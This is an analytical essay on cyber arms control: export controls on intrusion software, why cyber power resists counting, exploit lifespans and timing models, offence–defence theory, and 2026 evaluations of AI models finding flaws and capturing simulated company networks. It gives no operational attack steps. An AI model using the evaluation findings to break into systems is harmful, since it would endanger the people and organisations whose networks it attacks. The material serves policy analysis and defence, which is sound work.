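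The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. It also covered the technology, meaning the technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software. It did not cover the software itself, because the members did not want to require a license from everyone whose computer had a virus or who sent a sample to an antivirus company.

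Security researchers objected most to the control on knowledge. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes an exploit and explains to the software's maker how it works. If the maker is abroad, that explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software. The researcher might have to wait weeks for a license while the flaw remained unfixed. Even a conversation between two colleagues of different nationalities in the same American office could require a license. Commercial tools for testing a company's own defences also seemed to fall under the entry, because they work much like an attacker's tools.

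These fears grew in May 2015, when BIS proposed an American version stricter than the entry called for. The proposal would have required licenses for exports to every country except Canada and set a policy of refusing them for tools that used zero-days, flaws unknown to those who could fix them. BIS received more than 250 comments, most of them hostile, and withdrew the proposal. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of a Tokyo hacking contest because it could not be sure of complying with Japan's version of the rules. Researchers at the contest would have revealed new flaws to phone makers.

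The United States then went back to Wassenaar to change the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technical knowledge that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and they narrowed the software control to tools for creating, commanding or delivering intrusion software. BIS adopted its own version in 2021, with a broad exemption for ordinary security work. By then, eight years after the original agreement, the changes had met most of the researchers' specific complaints.

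The effect on the spyware trade was modest. A license requirement restricts sales only if the government is willing to refuse them. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's broad export license in 2016 after leaked documents exposed the spyware company's sales to repressive governments. German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. By contrast, the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to many governments with the approval of Israel's defence ministry, which applies much of the Wassenaar list although Israel is not a member.

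The entry would probably not cover a model such as Mythos 5. It applies to software specially designed to create or operate intrusion software, whereas a general-purpose model can write exploits because it is good at programming. Members would need Russia's agreement to widen the definition, and they would face the researchers' objection again on a larger scale, since the same model finds flaws for the people who fix them.

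## Why cyber power is hard to balance

Export controls work against states that lack a capability. Rivals that already have it will limit their own forces only if they can measure the balance between them, as the superpowers could with nuclear weapons. Nobody can yet measure the balance of cyber power, which *Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Power* (Devanny, 2024) defines as a state's ability to achieve its objectives in and through cyberspace.

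### What a balance of power means

The phrase has never had a single meaning. In 1953 the political scientist Ernst Haas counted eight, including one in which "balance" meant the dominance of a single state. Scholars mainly dispute whether a balance of power is a distribution, a policy or a tendency:

- As a distribution, it means that rivals have roughly equal strength, or at least that none can expect to dominate the others.
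- As a policy, it means that a government deliberately backs the weaker side. Britain did this for centuries against whichever state was strongest in continental Europe.
- As a tendency, it means that states that want to survive end up resisting a rising power, whether or not any of them is aiming for equality. Kenneth Waltz built his theory of international politics around this idea.

Politicians often exploit the ambiguity. A leader who promises to restore the balance may really want a comfortable margin over the other side.

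In *Realism in the Age of Cyber Warfare* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2021), Charles Kegley and Gregory Raymond describe the traditional image of the balance of power as a pair of scales, on which experienced statesmen add weight to the lighter side or take it off the heavier one. Whether balancing means keeping strength equal, backing the weaker side, or resisting a rising power, governments have to be able to compare the strength of states. Kegley and Raymond think that cyber weapons have made the usual comparisons unreliable.

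### What the nuclear powers could calculate

Each superpower could compare nuclear forces because the weapons were countable, their effects were fairly predictable, and some of them would survive any attack.

New START shows how the counting worked. The treaty text, which NTI hosts, set three limits for each side:

- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers;
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers;
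- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, whether deployed or not.

Each deployed missile or bomber counted as one towards New START's limit of 700. For warheads, the parties counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. A re-entry vehicle can carry only one warhead, which it protects as it falls back through the atmosphere. The earlier START treaty had instead assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads.

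Under New START, a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry. An American B-52 can carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles, so 40 B-52s would count as 40 warheads but could deliver 800. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that, because of this rule, the treaty might not reduce deployed warheads at all. But both governments could accept the rule because bombers take hours to arrive and are poorly suited to a surprise attack. They needed the most exact count for the missiles that could arrive within half an hour. In September 2022, in the last full exchange of figures before Russia suspended its participation, the United States declared 1,420 warheads and Russia declared 1,549.

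Nuclear forces that could survive a first strike made small errors in counting warheads tolerable. Suppose a state has 1,000 warheads, 300 of them on submarines that its rival cannot find and 700 on land. A strike that destroys 90 per cent of the warheads on land leaves the state with 370, and one that destroys 99 per cent leaves it with 307. If each attacking warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying one warhead on land, the attacker needs 700 for the first result and 1,400 for the second. The extra 700 destroy only 63 more warheads, and in both cases the victim can still devastate the attacker.

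This sum does not depend on a treaty, so the end of New START did not end the balance. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Advance.hr's *Kremlj traži hitne nuklearne pregovore* (2026), Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the lack of limits extremely dangerous in October and urged talks as soon as possible. Without inspections and data exchanges, each side's estimate of the other's forces will become less accurate, but each side can still see the other's silos and submarine bases by satellite.

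### The argument of *The Age of AI*

Henry Kissinger, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher asked in their 2021 book *The Age of AI* whether states could make the same calculation for cyber weapons and AI. Gardels, in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, quotes their central question: "At what point does superiority cease to be meaningful in terms of performance?" They also asked how far behind a state could be before it mattered in a crisis where both sides used everything they had. In the nuclear example, both answers come from the 307 warheads that remain. The three writers had no answer for cyber forces, and they expected each side to respond to the uncertainty by seeking every advantage it could.

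An essay for the Hoover Institution sets out Kissinger's reasons why cyber power is hard to balance. A cyber weapon works best if its owner hides its existence, or at least how much it can do. It often has civilian uses, so observers may not agree that it is a weapon. Analysts also cannot add up the harm a cyber arsenal could do, as they can for a nuclear or conventional one. The essay adds that cyber weapons are fairly cheap and that their users can deny responsibility. It warns that states may therefore strike first to avoid a knockout blow.

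Disclosure does not ruin every cyber weapon. A flaw remains useful against anyone who has not installed the fix, and *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study that found about 30 per cent of published flaws were still unpatched after a month. Flooding a website with traffic works even if everyone knows how it is done. But disclosure ruins many of the weapons that work against a careful opponent, and those matter most between major powers.

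A government can parade missiles or test them in view of foreign satellites without making them less dangerous, but if it demonstrated an exploit, the target would look for the flaw and fix it. Each side therefore sees only the cyber weapons that its rival has already used or lost. Inspection would be especially difficult, because an accurate declaration of a cyber arsenal would list the flaws the other side needed to fix.

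### Arsenals that decay

Even an owner with a full list of its exploits does not know how many will work next year. Someone else may find the flaw an exploit relies on, or the software's maker may accidentally remove it while rewriting the code.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) analyzed a rare dataset of more than 200 exploits that an unnamed group had acquired or developed since 2002. They estimated lifetimes from 127 of these, treating an exploit as dead once someone outside the group had publicly disclosed a flaw it relied on. They estimated an average life of 6.9 years, with about a quarter of exploits dying within 18 months and another quarter lasting more than nine and a half years. They found no characteristic, such as the operating system, that reliably predicted which exploits would last.

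The risk of death was roughly the same at every age, so they could describe the decline with an exponential curve:

number left = starting number × e^(−years ÷ average life).

If exploits last 6.9 years on average, a state that starts with 50 and adds none would have about 37 left after two years (50 × e^(−2 ÷ 6.9)). The data show slightly faster losses at first, with 71 per cent surviving two years, which would leave about 35. If AI made flaws so easy to find that the average life fell to six months, the state would have only about one left (50 × e^(−2 ÷ 0.5)).

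| Average life | Left after one year | Left after two years | New exploits needed each year to keep 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | 43 | 37 | 7 |
| 3 years | 36 | 26 | 17 |
| 1 year | 18 | 7 | 50 |
| 6 months | 7 | 1 | 100 |

The six-month figure is only an assumption, and the RAND data came from one group, whose exploits may not be typical. But as the average life of exploits falls, the number a state holds matters less than how fast it can replace them, which a rival would find even harder to observe. A good team can replace them quickly. In the RAND data, developers took a median of 22 days to turn a known flaw into a working exploit.

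Another RAND team, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons* that the US Marine Corps would need to spend $125 million to $375 million on replacements to keep at least five weapons working for five years, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year if the Marines keep exactly five. The range is wide because nobody knows how long each weapon will last. Phone makers issued minor updates every 20 days on average, while makers of industrial control systems issued them every 178 days, so weapons aimed at phones may need repair much more often than those aimed at factories.

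Rivals may also hold the same exploit without knowing it. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile in a typical year. This is lower than the lifetimes imply, partly because it comes from a larger sample that includes exploits of uncertain status. When a software maker fixes a flaw that two states have been saving, each loses a weapon without learning that the other has too. Long lifetimes also encourage governments to keep hidden stockpiles. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if flaws last long enough and others rarely rediscover them, even a US government review acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose them.

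### When to use an exploit

An exploit that may stop working gives its owner a reason to use it early. Axelrod and Iliev's model shows when the owner should wait instead. It depends mainly on three things:

- Persistence (P) is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the owner does not use it.
- Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does use it.
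- The stakes (s) are what the owner would gain by using it now. The owner knows this year's stakes but only the odds of what they will be in later years.

The owner chooses a threshold, T, and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high. A low threshold allows frequent use, but the owner may lose the exploit before an important occasion. If G(T) is the average gain when the owner uses the exploit, and w is the value today of one unit of gain next year, the exploit is worth

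V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes that depend on the roll of a die. They set w at 0.9 and assume that using an exploit halves its chance of surviving the year. If persistence is 0.8 and the threshold is 3, the owner uses the exploit in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time. The exploit is then worth 3 ÷ (0.28 + 0.24), or about 5.77. A threshold of 2 gives 5.75 and a threshold of 4 gives 5.43, so 3 is best.

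| Persistence | Best threshold | Chance of use in a year | Value of the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 50% | 7.69 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 67% | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 83% | 4.87 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 100% | 4.27 |

In this model, RAND's estimated average exploit life of 6.9 years corresponds to a persistence of about 0.87, so the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3. An average life of six months corresponds to about 0.14, so the owner should use the exploit at once, however low the stakes. A missile on a hidden submarine will still work next year, so its owner can hold it in reserve. Long before AI could hunt for bugs, Axelrod and Iliev concluded that more bug-hunting leads states to use their exploits sooner.

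Greater stealth also favours early use, because the owner can expect to use the exploit again. Rare but very large stakes favour waiting. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the owner of an exploit with a persistence of 0.8 should wait for one of the top three stakes instead of one of the top four. International crises probably resemble the second set of stakes, the one that doubles at each step. A year without attacks is therefore poor evidence that a rival has no exploits, since the rival may be saving them for a war.

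The model fits Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days. If each had an 87 per cent chance of lasting a year, the chance that all four would last was only about 57 per cent. Its makers also hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. In the model, both the risk of losing a zero-day and the worm's stealth favour early use, and the stakes were high. The worm disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, which probably delayed the programme by around six months.

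Users of the model have to guess the probabilities and put numbers on effects that nobody can measure, a fair objection raised in a University of Kent blog post. Axelrod and Iliev also acknowledge that they leave out a rival with exploits of its own. The formula is therefore more useful for showing whether a change in persistence or stealth should lead an owner to use an exploit sooner or wait longer than for calculating a launch date.

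### The same weapon against different targets

A nuclear warhead would devastate almost any city, but an exploit works only against certain versions of certain software, and its effect depends on what that software controls. Stuxnet spread to around 100,000 computers but did almost no damage outside Natanz, because it was built to sabotage only the equipment that ran the centrifuges.

Programs that wipe computers have caused very different amounts of damage. In 2012 an attack that American officials blamed on Iran hit 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, but oil kept flowing because the production systems were on separate networks. In 2017 Russian military hackers put a program called NotPetya into an update of Ukrainian accounting software. It spread through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck,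 and the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. The attackers probably could not have predicted the damage to within a factor of ten.

Even a complete list of exploits would not be enough to calculate a state's strength. Suppose a state has ten exploits against a rival's power grid, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is about 0.1 per cent. If all ten instead depend on access through the same firewall, which the defender has a 50 per cent chance of replacing in time, the probability that all ten fail is 50 per cent. An average of five exploits work in both cases, but only the first arsenal is a dependable threat. Nuclear planners also worry about shared faults, but they can test missiles and design forces that do not all depend on the same part.

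Estimates of what attacks cost are no more precise. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) cites earlier work in which estimates for offensive operations varied by a factor of a million. He concludes that a single balance between offence and defence is probably impossible to define, because the term can refer to money, damage, coercion or the likelihood of war.

States also differ in how much they have to lose from cyberattacks. As Gardels notes, a society becomes more vulnerable as it connects more of its power grids, air traffic control and armed forces to networks. North Korea is an extreme case of a state with few such connections. It has about a thousand public internet addresses, fewer than many universities, yet the FBI blamed its hackers for stealing $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The United States could shut down every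 North Korean website without doing comparable harm. The same cyber weapons therefore give a state much more power over a highly digital rival than over a poor and isolated one.

Cyber weapons let a weaker state do more damage than its overall strength would suggest, which complicates the balance of power but does not make states equal. Some writers call these weapons "the great equalizer," a phrase that Kegley and Raymond repeat in Ethics & International Affairs, but this overstates their effect. Devanny expects the most sophisticated operations to remain limited to the most capable states, and he thinks AI is more likely to entrench existing power relationships than to overturn them. North Korea can rob an American company, but it cannot sustain an intelligence operation on the scale of the US National Security Agency (NSA).

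Cyber weapons also make the older balances less certain. Kegley and Raymond describe a two-level arms race in which the great powers are buying more conventional weapons while they and several smaller powers develop cyber weapons that could paralyse them. An hour or so before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The same worry applies to nuclear forces, because the 300 warheads at sea deter an attack only if the order to launch can reach the submarines. *The Age of AI* therefore proposes that nuclear states review how well they could protect their command and early-warning systems from cyberattack.

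### Unknown attackers and borrowed hackers

Radar and satellites would trace a ballistic missile to its origin within minutes. Establishing who carried out a cyberattack, known as attribution, usually takes much longer. The WannaCry attack took place in May 2017, and the United States publicly blamed North Korea for it that December. Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya nearly eight months after it began. Governments may know who was responsible before they say so, because publishing the evidence could reveal how they got it. Attackers also plant false clues. Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea put code in their program that made it look North Korean.

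Late attribution makes a rival's strength harder to assess, though it does not prevent retaliation. Every government can revise its estimate of the same country after a missile test, but the victim of an anonymous intrusion may not know which country's capabilities to reassess, and may not discover the intrusion until long after it began. Attribution has improved a great deal, and the major powers can now expect their rivals to identify them eventually in most large attacks. But identifying who carried out past attacks reveals very little about the exploits a rival still has in reserve.

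Governments also use hackers who are not on their payroll. Lohn notes that some states shelter criminal gangs and influence or direct their attacks, and that some gangs include government hackers earning money on the side. The Conti ransomware gang publicly backed Russia in February 2022. Documents leaked in 2024 from I-Soon, a private Chinese company, showed that it broke into foreign networks and sold what it found to Chinese security agencies. After Russia invaded, Ukraine appealed for volunteers, and hundreds of thousands of people, most without advanced skills, joined its "IT Army" channel.

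It is hard to say how many hacking gangs and companies to count as part of a country's strength. A gang may work for a government one year and refuse the next, and a company that has never worked for a government may agree to in a war. AI makes this harder because companies build most of the leading models. The US government could not simply add Anthropic's best models to its arsenal, since the two have fought in court over the terms on which the armed forces may use them.

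### What the indices measure

Several organisations rank countries by cyber power anyway. The best known ranking is the National Cyber Power Index from Harvard University's Belfer Center, which covered 30 countries in 2020 and again in 2022. The researchers listed objectives a state might pursue, including surveillance at home, foreign intelligence, stronger defences and the destruction of an enemy's infrastructure. They scored each country's capability and intent on each objective, multiplied the two scores, and averaged the results.

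Multiplying capability by intent makes sense for ranking which countries are most active, but is much less suitable for measuring the balance of power. A country that scores 0.9 for capability and 0.2 for intent on some objective gets 0.18, while a country that scores 0.5 and 0.6 gets 0.30. In a war, the first country could change its intentions overnight, much faster than the second could build the capability it lacks.

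In 2021, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, instead wrote assessments of 15 countries in seven categories, such as intelligence, resilience and offensive capability, and sorted them into three tiers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, ranks almost all countries in its Global Cybersecurity Index, but only on their commitment to security, shown by measures such as laws, emergency teams and training. Governments supply much of the information themselves through questionnaires.

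| Country | Belfer 2020 | Belfer 2022 | IISS 2021 | ITU 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | Top tier | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | Second tier | 33 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | Second tier | 2 (tied) |
| Russia | 4 | 3 | Second tier | 5 (tied) |
| Japan | 9 | Below 10 | Third tier | 7 |
| Vietnam | Below 10 | 8 | Third tier | 25 |
| Israel | Below 10 | Below 10 | Second tier | 36 |

All three indices rank the United States first but disagree about nearly every other country, mostly because they measure different things. China is second in the index that gives higher scores for ambition and 33rd in the one that counts security measures. Israel's hackers are among the most skilled in the world, but Israel publishes little about its aims, and the Belfer index gives higher scores to states that openly pursue many objectives. Vietnam's rise into the Belfer top ten between 2020 and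 2022 was probably due in part to changes in the method, including an added objective.

A government can use the questions in the ITU's index to see which laws or emergency teams it lacks, and the IISS assessments are a good introduction to how each country organises its cyber forces. But researchers have to rely on published strategies, known attacks and numbers of specialists, so all the indices are weakest on the secret capabilities that would matter most in a war.

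Even with better data, a national score would not measure the balance of cyber power between states, because it describes one country on its own. The figure of 370 warheads, by contrast, describes what one state could still do to another after a particular attack. A national score also combines attack with defence, although excellent defences do not help a state retaliate. If the United States scores 80 and China 60, those scores do not show that either would win, or that a treaty that took ten points from each would leave both secure.

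The inputs to AI are easier to count. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing performance, measured across clusters of chips, and China had 15 per cent. These figures help in judging who can train and run the most AI, but they do not show how much that capacity would help either country against the other in a cyber conflict. A five-to-one lead in computing performance might be decisive, or it might matter little if the weaker side needed only one good exploit against a vital system.

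### A discovery that rivals cannot see

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own adoption of those standards to the first half of 2027.

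Three days earlier the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Britain's cyber agency, briefed by the United States, had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use. The work did not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance, according to a Financial Times report cited by Bloomingbit.

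Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves that software updates and payments come from the right sender. A state that could break an important algorithm might read its rivals' diplomatic traffic, including messages it had recorded years before, or disguise its own software as a genuine update. It could do this without a new base or visible military force. In the Second World War, Germany kept using its Enigma machines while Britain read many of its messages, and the British government kept the secret until the 1970s. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company, in 1970 and sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world for decades. Those governments could not estimate their own strength correctly because they did not know their machines were rigged.

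There is no public evidence that the United States has used the 2026 discoveries against anyone, and the advantage may be small if the methods need a lot of computing power or work only against older algorithms. But other governments cannot check either point. Moscow and Beijing know that the weaknesses exist, though unless they have found them too, they lack the details that Washington and London have. The relative strength of these states may have changed by an unknown amount on some unknown day before 5 December, and inspectors of weapons, chips or data centres would not have noticed.

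The announcement also made the discovery less useful as a weapon, because it gave everyone a reason to change algorithms. Its persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms, was already low, since two companies had found weaknesses independently and a third party might do the same. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser similarly argued in December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. But old equipment may take years to replace, and no announcement can protect messages that a rival has already copied.

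The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The joint statement did not announce a pause. A government that wanted to reassure its rivals would have to explain what it had learned, which would give them the capability.

### Stability without a count

States have nevertheless avoided a major cyber war. They spy on each other constantly and sometimes damage each other's computers, but no state is known to have started a war in response to a cyberattack. Iran answered Stuxnet with cyberattacks, including some on American banks. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and US forces attacked Iranian military computers instead. Lohn cites Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, who suggest that cyber operations can be a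 "pressure release valve" that lets governments respond without killing anyone.

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American scholars of cyber strategy, call the pattern "agreed competition". In their view, states have learned through years of contact that operations below the level of an armed attack are tolerable and more destructive ones are not. States could learn this by watching how others reacted, without counting each other's exploits. The states of eighteenth-century Europe likewise practised balance-of-power politics with very rough ideas of one another's armies and finances.

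Uncertainty can encourage restraint. An attacker that cannot be sure its exploits still work has a reason not to start a war that depends on them. It may also fear that malware like NotPetya would spread to its own companies. A state that lost a cyber conflict could still retaliate with missiles or bombers, so the nuclear balance discourages the worst cyberattacks even though nobody can calculate a cyber balance. Lohn quotes Huntley and Shives, who think it is more useful to ask how cyber capabilities have changed the overall balance between states.

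This view explains the record to date better than the Hoover Institution essay's fear of preemptive strikes, but it is less reassuring about the future. Much of the restraint may have come from the limits of the weapons, since skilled hackers were scarce and destructive attacks took months to prepare. Gardels also recalls that historians blame uncertainty about the balance of power for helping to turn a minor event into the First World War, after decades in which the European powers had mostly avoided fighting one another.

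Informal restraint also supports narrower agreements, such as promises not to attack hospitals or nuclear command systems. States can make these promises without knowing how many exploits their rivals have, because a breach would at least leave a victim and some evidence. A ceiling on cyber arsenals would require each government to give up weapons it had never admitted to having and trust that its rival had done the same.

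## Whether AI favours cyber attack or defence

It may be possible to tell whether a new technology helps attackers or defenders, even if nobody can count a rival's exploits. The offence–defence balance is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who introduced the theory in 1978, argued that states have more reason to fear one another when attacking is easy, even if none of them wants a war.

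The balance also affects how much effort governments should put into keeping AI from spreading. If better models help defenders more than attackers, their spread is less dangerous, and governments might be wise to get them to every hospital and water company. If they help attackers more, each month that a government keeps them out of hostile hands prevents some damage.

### Why there is no single balance

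Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, thinks the balance between attack and defence only makes sense for a particular operation. She compares the benefit of an attack, minus its cost, with the benefit of defending against it, minus the cost of the defence. All four quantities depend on who is attacking whom and what they want. Breaches are so common that many officials assume cyberspace favours the attacker, an assumption she calls dangerous and misguided.

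The main cost on both sides is skilled labour. A company that checks its code before release, scans its own systems and installs updates promptly is much harder to attack than one that runs the same software carelessly. Slayton attributes most failures of defence to bad management, and much of the attackers' success to their fairly simple goals. Stealing data only requires getting in and copying it, but damaging a machine also requires knowing how it works, and engineers often pass that knowledge on without writing it down.

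Slayton's main case is Stuxnet. The attackers needed to know exactly how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges. Gathering these details, which are not usually stored on computers, was the greatest expense. She concludes that the operation probably cost the United States and Israel far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months, about half the estimate given earlier. But the expense did not deter the attackers, because the programme mattered so much to both sides.

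If skilled labour is the main cost, AI that supplies the skill will make both attack and defence cheaper. Slayton's argument suggests that the savings will be smallest where attackers need knowledge that is not on any computer, which they will still have to pay for, and where defenders are badly managed, which buying a defensive AI will not fix.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance between attack and defence can shift even when both sides raise their efforts equally, so giving both the same improvement in their tools could still favour one side. They compare this to building a wall along a border. An attacker can walk round a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length does far more than double its value.

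Their model of software works similarly. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is

A × (N − D) ÷ N.

Greater effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful flaws, because the defender has probably found a different one. If each side finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. After that, the defender increasingly finds the same flaws as the attacker. The attacker's expected number falls to 0.9 when each side finds nine, and to zero when the defender finds all ten.

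Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that attackers and defenders search for flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. They also assume that developers add no new flaws, but in practice defenders would have to find flaws faster than developers create them. Given these two effects, Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-run impact of automated bug-finding ambiguous, but expect very good tools to favour defence in the long run.

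Their model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. This is true only if somebody fixes it.

### Eighteen arguments and four levels of AI

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn tried to cover the whole subject instead of one mechanism. He collected nine arguments from the literature that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He added 48 propositions about cyber conflict that Jervis, Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog had compiled. He then considered how AI might strengthen or weaken each argument and proposition, depending on how capable AI becomes.

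| Level of AI | What it can do | How it could help defenders | How it could help attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo (early 2025) | Speeds up people's work but makes too many mistakes to work alone | People of moderate skill secure their systems better | Experts write exploits faster |
| Reliable and independent | Does routine tasks without supervision | Small organisations can investigate alerts day and night | A few people can run many attacks at once |
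| Expert | Matches the best people, even on rare tasks | Any organisation can protect itself like a leading company | More groups gain skills that only the strongest states have now |
| Hard limits | Exceeds every expert, within the limits of mathematics and physics | More software comes with a proof that it is secure | AI may break encryption that nobody has proved secure |

AI could weaken some of the defenders' traditional advantages. Most serious attacks take a long time to prepare, which gives defenders a chance to notice them. If AI cut the preparation from months to days, a government could use cyberattacks in a crisis that would otherwise end before the attacks were ready. Lohn thinks this would help attackers even if defence sped up more than attack did.

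Attackers can also gain from making more attempts. Suppose each attempt on a company has a 1 per cent chance of success. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting in at least once. If AI lets the attacker make 1,000 attempts, the company has to cut the chance per attempt to 0.1 per cent to remain as safe as before. However, each extra attempt gives the defender another chance to discover the attacker.

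Other advantages of defence may grow. A defender can run the largest model it can afford on its own computers. An intruder has to use a small model on the victim's machines or send data out to a larger one, and the defender may notice either. Small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, because an expert AI could protect them just as well and they have fewer systems to protect.

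Lohn identifies 44 likely effects but does not conclude whether AI favours attack or defence overall. He calls his assessments preliminary, and this kind of brainstorming cannot show which effects will be largest. It does show that one side could gain the advantage without it being obvious. If attacks became easy enough, the owners of power grids or hospitals might disconnect useful services out of caution, and society would lose a great deal even if no attack took place.

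### What the models could do in 2026

Lohn wrote in April 2025 that AI was often too unreliable to work alone. A year later, the best models had roughly reached his expert level at finding and exploiting software flaws.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers have fixed both flaws.

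By 22 May, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and which often depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Human reviewers, in most cases at one of six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same proportion of the unchecked ones is serious, the scan found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The true number could be lower if the reviewers started with the most convincing reports.

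Independent evidence from companies supports the same conclusion. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous leading model.

The security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, on his blog Schneier on Security. He denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic agrees that publicly available models can already find large numbers of flaws. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by Mythos’s ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test that uses real software flaws, while its predecessor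 scored 66.6 per cent, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Schneier may be largely right about finding flaws, but Mythos is still unusually capable.

The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In one kind of test, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. They test one skill at a time, so the institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to capture the whole network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for its predecessor.

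Mythos failed on a second network, which imitated an industrial site, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers there. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later a newer version of Mythos captured the industrial network in three of ten attempts and the company network in six.

These simulations were easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but that it could not tell from its tests whether the model would succeed against good defences.

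### Attacks since September

For several months, real attacks did not increase as much as these results might suggest. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that by late September software makers had released fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

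Martin was reporting the views of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon expected attackers to gain more from AI, at least at first, because they can use it more freely. An attacker whose AI crashes a stranger's computer may try another target, but a hospital cannot let an unreliable AI shut down its computers whenever it suspects an intruder.

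On 24 November the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined cheap open models, or access bought from illegal resellers, with software that security professionals had written to test defences. The AI worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses it exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. The agency judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

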